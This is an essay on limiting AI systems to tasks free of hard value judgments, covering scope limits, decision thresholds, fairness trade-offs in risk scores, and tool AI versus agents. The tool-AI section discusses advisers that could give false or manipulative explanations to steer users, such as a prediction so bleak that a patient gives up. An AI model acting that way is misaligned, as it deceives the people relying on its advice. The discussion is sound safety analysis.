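# Narrowing an AI system's task so that it avoids hard value judgments

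## The strategy and the terms needed to assess it

Narrowing an AI system's task means giving it only work that doesn't require weighing right and wrong, so that people can use it without trusting its moral judgment. Engineers treated machines this way long before artificial intelligence. *Engineering Moral Machines*, Fisher, List and colleagues' report on a 2016 seminar of computer scientists and philosophers, describes two traditional methods. Operators run a machine only in a strictly controlled environment, as with automated trains and factory arms, or manufacturers give it very little power to change its surroundings, as with robotic floor cleaners. Fisher and colleagues thought many of these solutions no longer fit, because driverless cars and care robots work among people and need real physical abilities to do their jobs.

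The argument for narrowing runs as follows.

1. Machines cannot make some value judgments reliably.
2. People can choose a task in which those judgments do not arise.
3. Engineers can keep a machine to that task.
4. So people can use the machine for that task without first solving the problem of machine judgment.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) defend step 2 directly in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. Machine ethicists, who want to build moral reasoning into machines, argue that complex robots will need moral competence because they will behave in ways their engineers cannot foresee. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that people can instead restrict the context in which robots operate. The designers of AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, may not know what move it will make next, but this raises no moral problem because the program can act only on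 the board.

One machine ethicist objects that any ordinary situation can become a moral one as soon as somebody might get hurt. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins respond by distinguishing being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role in it. A therapy dog works among frail people in a care home, and its trainers make sure it is safe, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. The distinction is sound, but it helps only where a person is available to take the moral role that the machine lacks.

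The argument also requires that the remaining task be worth doing, a condition the four steps leave out. Go shows that tasks free of moral judgment exist, but writers on AI alignment hope for much more. *Task AGI*, an entry on a research forum, considers a very powerful general system that carries out limited orders one at a time. Describing to it what would count as safely curing cancer, without killing patients or causing other side effects, might be simpler than describing everything of value. The entry says this would reduce the difficulty from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult", and adds that such a system would remain a temptation to its users for as long as they could give it orders.

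### What counts as a hard value judgment

A hard value judgment is a choice between things that matter, where the facts do not settle the answer and nobody can rely on the system to choose well.

The first half of this definition separates value judgments from difficult questions of fact. Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, describe a politician who must decide whether to allow a chemical plant near a pristine forest. How much contaminated water would escape through a cheap filter is a factual question that measurement can answer, though experts may get it wrong for years. How much contamination the new jobs would justify is a value judgment, which even a perfect forecast would not settle. The politician approves the plant on condition that it installs a good filter and replants trees, but someone who cared more about the forest could accept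 all the same figures and still refuse.

Ordinary words often combine description and evaluation. *Meaningful human control over opaque machines* (Robbins, 2020) discusses software that labels images. "Man" and "black bag" are descriptions that anyone can check, while "bad" is purely an evaluation. "Suspicious" is both, because it describes someone as, say, alone and loitering, and counts this against them. A designer who adds "suspicious" to the list of labels has put a value judgment into what looks like a recognition task.

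The philosopher Ruth Chang uses a similar term, "hard choice", more narrowly. In *Human in the Loop!*, she uses it for a choice between options that are "on a par", meaning that each is better in some respects and neither is better overall, yet they are not equal. The choice between becoming a physician and becoming an architect may be like this. Chang separates such choices from uncertainty. Flipping a coin may be a reasonable way to choose between two sealed boxes, but it does not properly settle a choice between options on a par. Hard value judgments include these choices as well as cases with a right answer that a wise person would find and the machine would not.

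Judging whether a given system can be relied on takes evidence. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 moral scenarios to five leading language models. All five gave the same verdict on 79. The other 21 were mostly cases that moral philosophers already dispute, and on these the models agreed about as often as they would by chance. Madur selected these 21 because the models disagreed on them, which partly explains the low agreement. The study also had no answer key, and models can agree and be wrong. Still, on these 21 cases, the answer a user got depended on which model they asked.

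Instability within a single model is more damaging, and *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) found a good deal of it in the four models it tested. The study took 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and used a language model to rewrite each one while keeping the conflict the same. Small edits, such as changing a trivial detail, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the range of variation from running the models repeatedly on the same text. Retelling the story from a different point of view flipped 24.3%. The flips clustered in morally ambiguous cases. Stronger models have since replaced those four, and the percentages may well have fallen.

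But steadier verdicts would not be enough. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports on a language model trained on moral arguments that it scored itself. After the training, its verdicts stayed stable when the researchers reordered the material. But when given each side's account of a quarrel in turn, it still sided with each narrator in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before the training. It also accepted the user's framing of events somewhat more often.

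Some philosophers think the obstacle is one of principle. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that no benchmark could measure whether a system's decisions are morally correct. *What machines shouldn't do* concludes that people should not delegate evaluations to machines at all, since nobody can say how effective a machine is at making them. If these philosophers are right, the limit on a system's task should be permanent, but if the only problem is instability, a better model could be given a wider scope. The argument for narrowing can start from the weaker claim that relying on a system takes some evidence that it chooses well, and that there is no agreed way to get this evidence for disputed moral cases.

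### The test for a scope limit

A system's scope is the set of questions, actions, objects, places and times in which its operators allow it to work. A scope limit is a rule or technical constraint that keeps the system within that scope. **A scope limit succeeds if, for every case inside it, the right action follows from facts the system can reliably detect.**

More exactly, there must be a rule that uses only the detectable facts of a case and returns the right action for every case inside the limit. A single pair of cases refutes such a rule if the system detects the same facts in both but they call for different actions, because the rule will be wrong in one of them. If a better sensor could distinguish the two cases, the failure is factual. But if people who knew all the facts would still have to weigh one good against another, a better sensor will not help. A residual case is one that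 still requires a hard value judgment with the limit in place.

A chess program passes this test. Everything that bears on its choice is on the board, which it reads without error, and the rules fix what counts as winning. Finding the best move may take an enormous amount of calculation, but LaCroix and Luccioni are surely right that opening with the Queen's Gambit is not a moral decision. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) argue in *Why Machine Ethics?* that engineers know how to build a good chess computer because its goal is to win games, but that no clear specification exists for moral behavior.

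In *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, Rossi and Mattei (2018) propose that designers set ethical boundaries and leave the system free to pursue its goal within them. One of their examples is a film recommender for children. A parent gives the system examples of films that the child may and may not watch. The system learns the parent's restrictions from these examples and the child's tastes from feedback, and the designer sets how far the restrictions override the tastes.

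Suppose the next film is about a boy in wartime whose mother dies on screen. The system can detect the death, the blood, the language and the age rating, but these don't settle whether a particular ten-year-old should see the film. It matters both that children come to understand war and that they are not badly frightened, so two careful parents with the same facts could decide differently. The parent's examples help only if the parent has already thought about a film like this one. The system's task is very narrow, since it only recommends films or holds them back, but it still requires a hard value judgment.

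The parent could switch to a flat rule that forbids everything above a certain age rating. The filter would then give a definite answer for every film, but it would block some films that the child ought to see and let through some cruel ones with a mild rating. People can easily mistake a definite answer for a right one. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) describes the same gap in organizations' use of AI, where a system can competently confirm that a proposal satisfies a rubric without establishing that the rubric captures what the organization ought to care about.

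### Where the judgment goes

Narrowing a task can remove a judgment that the system would otherwise have to make, or it can pass that judgment to a person before or after the system runs.

A hard value judgment disappears when the situation that called for it no longer arises. Allen and colleagues imagine a driverless train, out of control, with five railway workers on one track and a child on the other. If the railway keeps everybody off the line while trains are running, neither the train nor its designer nor a controller has to choose between the workers and the child. The choice could return if people got onto the line anyway.

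More often, the person who sets the limit makes the judgment beforehand. Yale Scientific's *Machine Morality* describes a thermostat as having sensitivity to temperature and the autonomy to turn on a furnace, and nothing more. Its task is easy because a person has already made the value judgment. In a care home, for example, whoever sets the dial has weighed one resident's comfort against another's, and both against the heating bill. The parent with the flat rule about age ratings has also made the judgment in advance.

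A system can also leave the judgment to a person by passing on the cases it does not settle. Colin Allen once drove from Texas to California and tried to buy fuel with a credit card almost 2,000 miles from home. The card company's computer flagged the purchase as suspicious, and an employee removed the flag after Allen telephoned and explained. Chang wants designers to build this transfer in deliberately, with machines that recognize hard choices and bring in a human. Chang told Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, that people can settle such choices by committing themselves to one option, which machines cannot do for them. This transfer depends on the system noticing that a case is hard. *Task AGI*, which proposes that a system should query its user, likewise notes that someone or something must first identify the situation as ambiguous.

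Only removing a judgment eliminates it. Moving it to a person can still be an improvement, because someone who sets a limit in advance has time to consult others, and someone who receives a hard case can look into its details. But the strategy then depends on how well that person judges and whether they realize the judgment is theirs to make.

In their book *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen distinguish operational from functional morality. Wallach explains in *The Conscience Of The Machine* that a machine is operationally moral to the extent that its designers can predict every situation it will meet and design its behavior accordingly. Once they can no longer do so, the machine needs functional morality, because it must process moral considerations itself when choosing what to do. Limiting a system's scope is an attempt to keep operational morality sufficient. Wallach doubts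 that this can last. He argues in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* that developers must either build some moral decision-making into autonomous systems or stop extending those systems to ever more activities. Advocates of narrowing can choose the second option.

The success test, however, is stricter than Wallach and Allen's distinction. Yale Scientific offers a care robot as a case of operational morality because its designers can foresee that a patient will refuse medication and can program a response. But a patient may refuse out of confusion or after careful thought, and the robot may be unable to tell which. Even if it could, someone would have to decide how much a confused person's refusal should count. The designers have foreseen the type of situation but have not found an action that is right every time it occurs.

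Designers can limit an AI system in several ways. A limit to advice leaves every action to a person. Corti, for example, listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack and reports them to the operator. A limit on setting restricts the system to stated places and conditions, such as certain roads in certain weather. A limit on targets allows a weapon to fire only at certain kinds of object. A limit on capability leaves a system unable to do anything except its task. A limit by instruction applies to a system that could do many other things but is told to do only the task its operators have chosen.

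## Finding the value judgments inside a narrow task

A short description of a task can leave out most of the choices involved in doing it. Before a system can "score defendants for their risk of reoffending", for example, someone has to decide what counts as reoffending and over how many years, what score makes a defendant "high risk", and whether the system's mistakes may fall more heavily on some groups than on others. A designer has to find these choices before judging whether limiting the system's scope avoids hard value judgments.

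The procedure is to list every choice in the system's task, including those its builders made once for all cases, and to ask what determines the right answer to each. If a measurement or a rule determines it, the choice is factual. If people could agree on every fact and still want different answers, as with the chemical plant near the forest, the choice is a value judgment.

A decision can matter to people without requiring anyone to weigh one good against another, so a designer has to check each decision separately. LaCroix and Luccioni would expect to find value judgments in almost any system in practical use. A healthcare robot, for example, may have to put one patient ahead of another, and they infer that systems in the real world will sometimes have to make decisions with moral weight. That inference seems hasty. A postal machine that misreads a postcode could delay somebody's medicine,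 but the address on the envelope still fixes where the letter should go.

### Evaluative category words

Many tasks take the form "find every X", and the value judgment is often in the word that replaces X. Suppose a moderation system's only task is to remove hate speech. One user posts a slur in order to report that a stranger shouted it at her. Another uses no slur but writes that everyone of a certain religion should be driven out of town. Two moderators could agree on what each post says, who wrote it and who is likely to read it, and still disagree about whether either is hate speech, because people use the term, like Robbins's "suspicious", to condemn as well as to describe.

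Any category word can be checked the same way, by asking whether two careful people who agree on all the facts could still disagree about whether it applies. They could disagree about "dangerous", "appropriate" or "excessive", but not about "contains a word from this list" or "arrested within two years". Legal terms such as "military objective" need the check too, even where a treaty defines them.

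A designer can replace the evaluative word with a description that a machine can check. The website could define hate speech as any post containing a slur from a published list. Like the parent's flat rule about age ratings, this would settle every case but get some of them wrong. It would remove the victim's report and leave up the call to drive people out of town, when most people would want the opposite. Whoever adopts the list should state that they are accepting these errors in order to have a rule the system can follow.

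More often, nobody writes a definition. Developers train the system on examples that people have labeled, and its working definition of the category comes from thousands of small decisions by the labelers. LaCroix and Luccioni describe two problems with such labels. The first is the choice of categories. ImageNet, a widely used training collection of more than 14 million images, takes its categories, including "harlot" and "chimneysweep", from word hierarchies that date from the 1980s. The second is mislabeling, which affects an average of 3.3% of the items in some of the most commonly used datasets, including ImageNet. Anyone can correct the label "dog" on a photograph of a cat, but looking more closely at a photograph labeled "harlot" won't correct that label, because the fault lies in having the category.

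A factual label can also stand in for something else. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, explain that tools for predicting recidivism, or reoffending, estimate the probability of a future arrest. Police records show whether an arrest took place, but people commit crimes without being caught, and police sometimes arrest innocent people. If officers patrol one neighborhood more heavily than another, its residents will appear to reoffend more often even if they behave no differently. Using arrest as a substitute for crime is therefore a choice about which errors to accept, and it belongs on the designer's list even though the label "arrested" is factual.

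### The decision threshold

Most classifiers produce a probability, and someone must decide how high it has to be before the system acts. Suppose a system screens cases for a condition such as fraud or a tumor, and let p be the probability that a given case has it. Let C_FP be the harm from a false alarm (a false positive) and C_FN the harm from a miss (a false negative), and assume that correct decisions cause no harm.

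If the system flags the case, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it lets the case pass, it is wrong with probability p, and the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

**p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)**

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2, and the system should flag any case that is more likely than not to have the condition. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, and the system should flag many cases that probably don't have the condition.

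Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general form of this rule and notes that the costs need not be in money, but could be wasted time or the severity of an illness. Only their ratio affects the threshold. The formula therefore separates a factual question, whether p is accurate, from a value judgment about how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss. Data about the classifier can answer only the factual question. If p is accurate, about 30% of the cases with an estimate of 30% will turn out to have the condition.

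A team makes this judgment even if it never discusses how bad each kind of error would be. Elkan points out that standard learning algorithms maximize accuracy, which implicitly sets the threshold at 50%. That threshold treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad.

Elkan's example of credit card purchases shows how much the threshold can vary within one task. Refusing an honest purchase costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. Approving an honest purchase earns 2% of the price, while approving a fraudulent one loses the whole price. For a $50 purchase, refusing an honest customer leaves the bank $21 worse off than approving the purchase, and approving a fraudulent purchase leaves it $70 worse off than refusing it. The bank should therefore refuse when the probability of fraud exceeds 21/91, or about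 23%. For a $1,000 purchase, the threshold is about 4%.

These are the bank's costs. For Colin Allen, trying to buy fuel almost 2,000 miles from home, a refused card could have been much worse than a $20 annoyance. The formula works with either the bank's figure or the customer's, and someone has to choose which to use.

In criminal justice, people disagree widely about how to weigh the two kinds of error. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that failing to identify a future reoffender is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. In the formula, a ratio of 2.6 gives a threshold of about 28%, and a ratio of 15 gives about 6%. The same defendant, with a 15% chance of reoffending, would be low risk under the first threshold and high risk under the second.

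Even with the postal machine, someone must set a threshold for how confident it should be in its reading before it sends a letter on instead of passing it to a clerk. So almost every classifier that works under uncertainty involves at least one judgment about how bad different outcomes are. This need not be a strong objection to narrowing, because many of these judgments are easy. A postal manager can weigh late letters against clerks' wages and be roughly right. The judgment is hard when different errors harm different people, or when they involve goods as different as one person's liberty and another's safety.

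### Inductive risk and the option of reporting probabilities

Philosophers of science argued about this threshold decades before machine learning made it a practical matter. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that scientists accept and reject hypotheses even though evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form. Carl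 Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and leave the decisions to the people who use those probabilities. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A physician wants to know whether it is safe for children, and a veterinarian whether it is safe for pet monkeys. The evidence might be strong enough to justify using the batch on the monkeys but not on the children. Declaring the batch safe or unsafe would then serve one of them badly, but reporting a probability would let each apply a different threshold.

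For an AI system, this means the software reports a score and each user decides what to do with it. Someone who knows what the score is for then weighs the consequences, which is a real advantage over a fixed threshold that a vendor chose for all its customers. But there are two serious objections.

Rudner anticipated Jeffrey's proposal and answered that a scientist who reports a probability still accepts a hypothesis, namely that the probability has that value. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept these hypotheses either, though he admitted that the objection was among the weightiest against his view. The dispute is easier to settle for software. A developer who releases a program that prints "30%" has decided that its estimates are accurate enough to use, even if nobody accepts a hypothesis each time it prints one. How accurate the estimates need to be depends on what happens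 if they are wrong. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* makes a similar point about test scores.

This 2025 paper discusses a contest to predict people's life outcomes, where low scores suggested that these outcomes are only weakly predictable. Wrongly drawing that conclusion could deprive people of effective policies, while wrongly drawing the opposite one could lead governments to trust algorithms too much. Deciding what to conclude from the scores therefore involves weighing the harms of these two mistakes.

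*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) raises the other objection, that scientists make many such choices before they have any probability to report. Its main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed rats dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, and looked for liver tumors. Pathologists have read the same slides from the female rats at least three times, in 1978, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the paper industry's request, and counted a different number of tumors each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 disagreed on many slides and settled those by majority vote.

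Pathologists have to decide how to classify borderline growths, even though "tumor" is a descriptive word. Calling them all benign makes dioxins look safer and risks regulation that is too weak, while calling them all malignant risks regulation that is needlessly strict. Maine relaxed its rules after the 1990 reading. Hiding each rat's dose from the pathologists would normally help, because any bias would then affect dosed and undosed rats alike. It could not work fully here, because the higher doses had visibly poisoned the rats' livers, and most of the borderline growths were in those high-dose rats.

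Suppose a company trained a model on the 1990 labels. An output of "30% chance of a tumor" would mean roughly that a majority of those seven pathologists would have seen a tumor in 30% of similar slides. A regulator could apply a very cautious threshold to that figure without knowing how cautious the pathologists had already been. Jeffrey's proposal lets users set the final threshold, but it can't give them control over the judgments that went into the labels, so the designer has to trace those judgments back to the people who made them.

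In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics of Rudner's original argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, applies work on inductive risk to machine learning. He argues that machine learning systems contain values much as human decisions do, because people must make trade-offs when designing them.

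### Conflicts between criteria

Even when everyone agrees on the categories and on how bad each kind of error is, a task may have two reasonable standards of success that no system can meet together. A well-known example is COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica analyzed its scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe answered that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, since black and white defendants with that rating reoffended at about the same rate.

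Chouldechova reanalyzed the data, which covered 6,150 black and white defendants with scores from 2013 and 2014, and found that both claims were correct. Some critics had said that ProPublica set the cutoff for "high risk" too low, at 4, and should have used 7. The imbalance remained at 7 as well. It had to, for a reason that takes four quantities to explain:

- The base rate, p, is the proportion of a group that reoffends.
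- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the proportion of high-risk ratings that turn out to be correct.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the proportion of non-reoffenders whom the tool rates high risk.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the proportion of reoffenders whom the tool rates low risk.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly rates p × (1 − FNR) × N of them high risk. For every correct high-risk rating there are (1 − PPV)/PPV incorrect ones. Multiplying these gives the number of false alarms, and dividing by the (1 − p) × N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

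**FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)**

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate but different reoffending rates, their false positive rates must differ, as long as some high-risk ratings are wrong. For example, a tool might rate two groups of 3,000 people. In both, 60% of its high-risk ratings are correct and it misses 35% of reoffenders.

| | Group A | Group B |
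|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 1,500 (50%) | 1,200 (40%) |
| Reoffenders with a high-risk rating | 975 | 780 |
| Non-reoffenders with a high-risk rating | 650 | 520 |
| Proportion of high-risk ratings that are correct | 60% | 60% |
| Proportion of non-reoffenders rated high risk | 43% | 29% |

A person who will not reoffend is about one and a half times as likely to get a high-risk rating in group A as in group B. The designer could lower group A's false positive rate to 29%, but only by giving up something else. If group A's high-risk ratings are to stay 60% correct, the tool must miss about 57% of the group's reoffenders instead of 35%. If it still misses only 35%, high-risk ratings will be 69% correct in group A and 60% correct in group B, so the same rating will mean different things in the two groups. The base rates in the Broward County data were 51% for black defendants and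 39% for white defendants, a slightly larger gap than in this example.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result that applies to scores without any cutoff. They consider three conditions. Among people with a score of 30%, about 30% should reoffend in each group, and likewise for every other score. The average score of reoffenders should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of non-reoffenders. A method can satisfy all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and it can come close only if one of these exceptions nearly holds. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, so a court that went back to using judges' own probability estimates would face the same conflict, though it might be harder to see.

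The problem arises because prediction is imperfect. If a tool could predict perfectly who would reoffend, it would make no errors to distribute between groups, and no one would need to set a threshold. Better prediction can reduce the number of people these judgments affect. It helps much less with a category such as "hate speech", where moderators may disagree about a post even when they know everything relevant about it.

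There are good arguments for each standard. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if a rating means different things in different groups, whoever uses it has an incentive to treat people with the same rating differently because of their group. But people who will not reoffend have done nothing to deserve a higher score than similar people in another group. Chouldechova shows that they can serve more time as a result when a high-risk rating brings a longer sentence. If the rating adds 12 months, the average non-reoffender in group A serves about 1.7 months more than the average non-reoffender in group B. This supports giving more weight to false positive rates when courts use the scores to punish. Some agencies instead use risk scores to decide who gets help to stay out of trouble. The argument changes there because a high-risk rating may be a benefit.

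There are other possible standards too. Berk, Heidari and colleagues, in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, distinguish at least six kinds of fairness and examine the trade-offs among them and with accuracy. Another standard requires the tool to rate the same proportion of each group as high risk. Chouldechova finds this hard to justify for predicting reoffending, but notes that the law may require something like it in hiring. Where the law requires a particular standard, legislators have already made the choice. Otherwise someone connected with the system has to choose, and as Chouldechova says, fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

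### What the audit produces

The audit produces a list of value judgments, each marked *removed*, *settled in advance* or *open*. A judgment is removed if the county or company has eliminated the need for it. It is settled only if a named person with the authority to make it has done so and written down the answer. Otherwise it stays open. For an imaginary county that uses risk scores to decide whom to hold before trial, part of the list might look like this.

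| Judgment | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which defendants get the limited places in drug treatment | Removed | The county now pays for a place for everyone who needs one |
| Whether a new arrest counts as reoffending, and for how long | Settled in advance | The chief judge chose arrests within two years |
| How much worse a miss is than a false alarm | Settled in advance | The director of pretrial services chose five to one, which puts the threshold at about 17% |
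| Whether to equalize false positive rates or the meaning of a rating | Open | The vendor's default equalizes the meaning, and nobody at the county has considered it |
| Whether a high-risk rating outweighs a defendant's duty to care for a sick child | Open | A judge must decide in each case |

The vendor's default is listed as open even though the software always gives a definite answer. The same goes for a 50% threshold that nobody chose. Requiring a name makes such defaults visible and gives defendants and their lawyers someone to question, though it doesn't make that person's answer correct. The director's ratio of five to one is within the range of estimates that Chouldechova cites, but so are three to one and twelve to one.

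The designer has some options for handling judgments that are still open. The county could ask the chief judge to choose between the fairness standards in advance. It could narrow the task further, perhaps by not scoring defendants who care for young children, although someone would then have to decide whether that is fair to everyone else. Or it could have the system decline such cases and pass them to a judge.

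An audit can easily miss a value judgment. An auditor would find the pathologists' leanings only by asking how the slides were labeled, and a county that buys a finished product may have no way to ask. A completed list can also go out of date without any change to the software. If the county starts using the same scores to offer job training, the director's five-to-one ratio no longer applies, because a false alarm then means an unneeded place on a course instead of weeks in jail.

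## Limiting a system to advice: tool AI

When an audit leaves a value judgment open, a designer can limit the system to giving advice and leave every action to a person. Such a system is called a tool AI. An agent chooses actions in pursuit of a goal and carries them out itself. The imaginary county's risk score is already a tool in this sense, since a judge decides whom to hold. Writers on AI safety have asked whether the same limit would work for far more capable systems.

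### Karnofsky's proposal

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for tool AI in May 2012. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) reprints it from a longer critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on how to give a very powerful AI safe goals. Karnofsky criticized the group for assuming that such a system would be an agent.

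Karnofsky's model is Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each for distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky describes the general pattern as two steps:

1. Calculate which action A would maximize a chosen quantity P, given the existing data D.
2. Explain the result to the user, including what A is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions score highly on P.

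Both a tool and an agent first calculate which action would maximize some quantity P, but the tool then explains the result to its user, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all modern software. Watson, the program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as well have displayed its top candidate answers with a score for each. Neither of the tool's steps instructs it to bring about a high value of P in the world, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect its explanations to be deceptive.

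Some critics objected that a system has to act to gather data. Karnofsky answered that the tool takes its data as fixed, and that if more data would help, it can recommend collecting some. People could later give the system more autonomy by dropping approval steps, but only after seeing from its performance that those steps were unnecessary.

Limiting a system to advice is meant to let people, rather than the system, judge whether a plan is acceptable. This is valuable because the criterion for scoring plans almost always leaves something out, and people can reject some of the bad suggestions that result. Google Maps has no score for a driver's wish to avoid the road where a friend died, but the driver can see the road on the map and choose another. A driverless car with the same scoring rule would take that road.

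Limiting a system to advice works only if the person can see what is wrong with the plan. The system still has to produce a report, so the test for a scope limit now is whether the facts the system can detect settle what the report should show.

### Choosing what to report

Karnofsky had also written the tool out as a short program, in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. For each possible action a, the program predicts an outcome f(a, D) from its data and scores that outcome with a function U, which represents what the user wants. It then reports

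**the action a with the highest U(f(a, D))**

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied on its behalf in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). Yudkowsky argued that a tool AI needs four parts, which work out what the user wants, predict outcomes, search for good actions, and explain the result, and that nobody had described how to build them. An agent also needs the first three, so Yudkowsky thought most of the difficulty remains even if the program only gives advice.

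The search matters because no program can try every possible action. Yudkowsky compares the search to solving a Rubik's Cube. A computer can work out exactly where any sequence of moves leads, but there are far too many sequences to check, so practical methods use shortcuts and settle for a good solution. The plan a user sees therefore depends on both U and which plans the shortcuts make easy to find.

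Explaining a plan raises the question of values more directly. A user who asks about a plan's effects wants to know about the ones they care about. Suppose there are two ways to get Yudkowsky's grandmother out of a burning house, and one of them destroys her music collection. A program that gives no weight to music might describe both as "grandmother rescued". Its designer could make it list every physical change that each plan would cause, but the list would be too long to read. Any usable list has to leave some effects out, so someone must decide which ones are too unimportant to include.

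Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, reached a similar conclusion in *Tools versus agents* (2012). He imagines asking a very capable tool how to prevent human suffering and getting a long list of ways to kill everybody, with the good plans too far down to find or missing altogether. People could at least see from such a list that they had chosen a bad criterion, and correct it. But realistic plans would look more like "fund this laboratory and send this email to that politician", and readers would depend on the summary to know where a plan would lead. Nor could people choose the rule for summarizing by comparing sample summaries, because they wouldn't know what the plans involved. Armstrong thinks the best they could do is spot-check.

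In the comments under Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky pointed out that ordinary software handles these problems. Google Maps doesn't reason as a driver does, and a printout of its calculations would mean nothing to most people, yet its map shows them what they need. Yudkowsky doubted that this would carry over to more complex systems. The winning entry in a million-dollar contest to predict Netflix users' film ratings blended 107 algorithms, and finding out why it recommended a given film would be much harder. Karnofsky suspected that the winning team had good ways to find out, though neither he nor Yudkowsky had checked.

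The map works so well partly because drivers can easily recognize a bad route, and partly because its designers knew in advance what most drivers care about, such as time and tolls. The designers had therefore already made the judgment about what to display. That judgment becomes harder to make in advance as plans become less familiar, because people don't know beforehand which consequences they will want to hear about.

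Yudkowsky also worried about how a program would choose its words. A designer might score explanations by how accurate the user's beliefs are afterwards. In an example from a commenter on the debate of how this could fail, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program predicts death so bleakly that the patient gives up and dies, so the prediction is accurate and the treatment costs nothing. If the designer instead scores explanations by how well things turn out, the program may give false explanations whenever they would lead to a better outcome.

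Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, offers a way around this problem. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, distinguishes advice optimized for results from advice that estimates the results of each action. Let P(a | m) be the probability that a client takes action a after reading message m, and let V(a) be the value of the result. A designer could train an adviser to choose the message with the highest expected value,

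**Σ P(a | m) × V(a)**, summed over the possible actions.

The adviser can then raise its score by making m more persuasive. If it instead estimates V(a) for each action and prints the estimates, the calculation doesn't use P(a | m), and training doesn't reward the adviser for influencing the client's choice. Drexler adds that competition may still favor products whose messages are appealing in harmful ways. The distinction is a good answer to the worry about manipulation, but it doesn't settle which actions to include or how to measure V.

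### Ranking three treatment plans

An imaginary patient of 74 has a slow-growing cancer, and a program compares three plans. Suppose that all its estimates are accurate.

| Plan | Alive after one year | Alive after five years | Alive after five years without lasting disability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 85% | 60% | 42% |
| Drugs | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Monitoring only | 95% | 35% | 35% |

The program ranks surgery first if it goes by survival after five years, monitoring first if it goes by survival after one year, and drugs first if it counts only survival without disability. No further medical fact would show which ranking is right. A patient who wants above all to see a grandchild born next spring has a good reason to choose monitoring, and another patient with the same cancer has a good reason to choose surgery.

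The program could combine the columns, but someone would then have to choose the weights. Suppose it counts surviving five years with a disability as a fraction w of surviving five years without one. Surgery then scores 42 + 18w and drugs score 45 + 5w, so surgery scores higher whenever w is above 3/13, or about 0.23. Choosing w is a value judgment, like choosing the ratio between a miss and a false alarm, though both can look like technical settings.

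Choosing which options to list also involves value judgments. The program might leave out a half dose of the drugs because no trial has tested it, or leave out comfort care because its designer defined the task as treating the cancer. The patient can reject any plan on the screen but can't choose one the program left out. The table also has no column for months spent in hospital or for the burden on a husband who would have to nurse the patient, and nothing on the screen indicates that these are missing.

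Wording can matter as much as the figures. "Six in ten patients are alive five years after surgery" and "four in ten patients die within five years of surgery" give the same information, but a frightened patient may respond to them differently. Calling the third plan "monitoring" makes it sound more responsible than calling it "no treatment."

The clinic can remove one of these judgments from the program by showing the table without a ranking. As in Jeffrey's proposal, the system reports probabilities and the patient supplies the values. This works fairly well with three plans and three columns, and a doctor can ask about whatever the table omits. If the program had found four thousand possible plans, it would need a criterion for discarding nearly all of them before anybody saw them.

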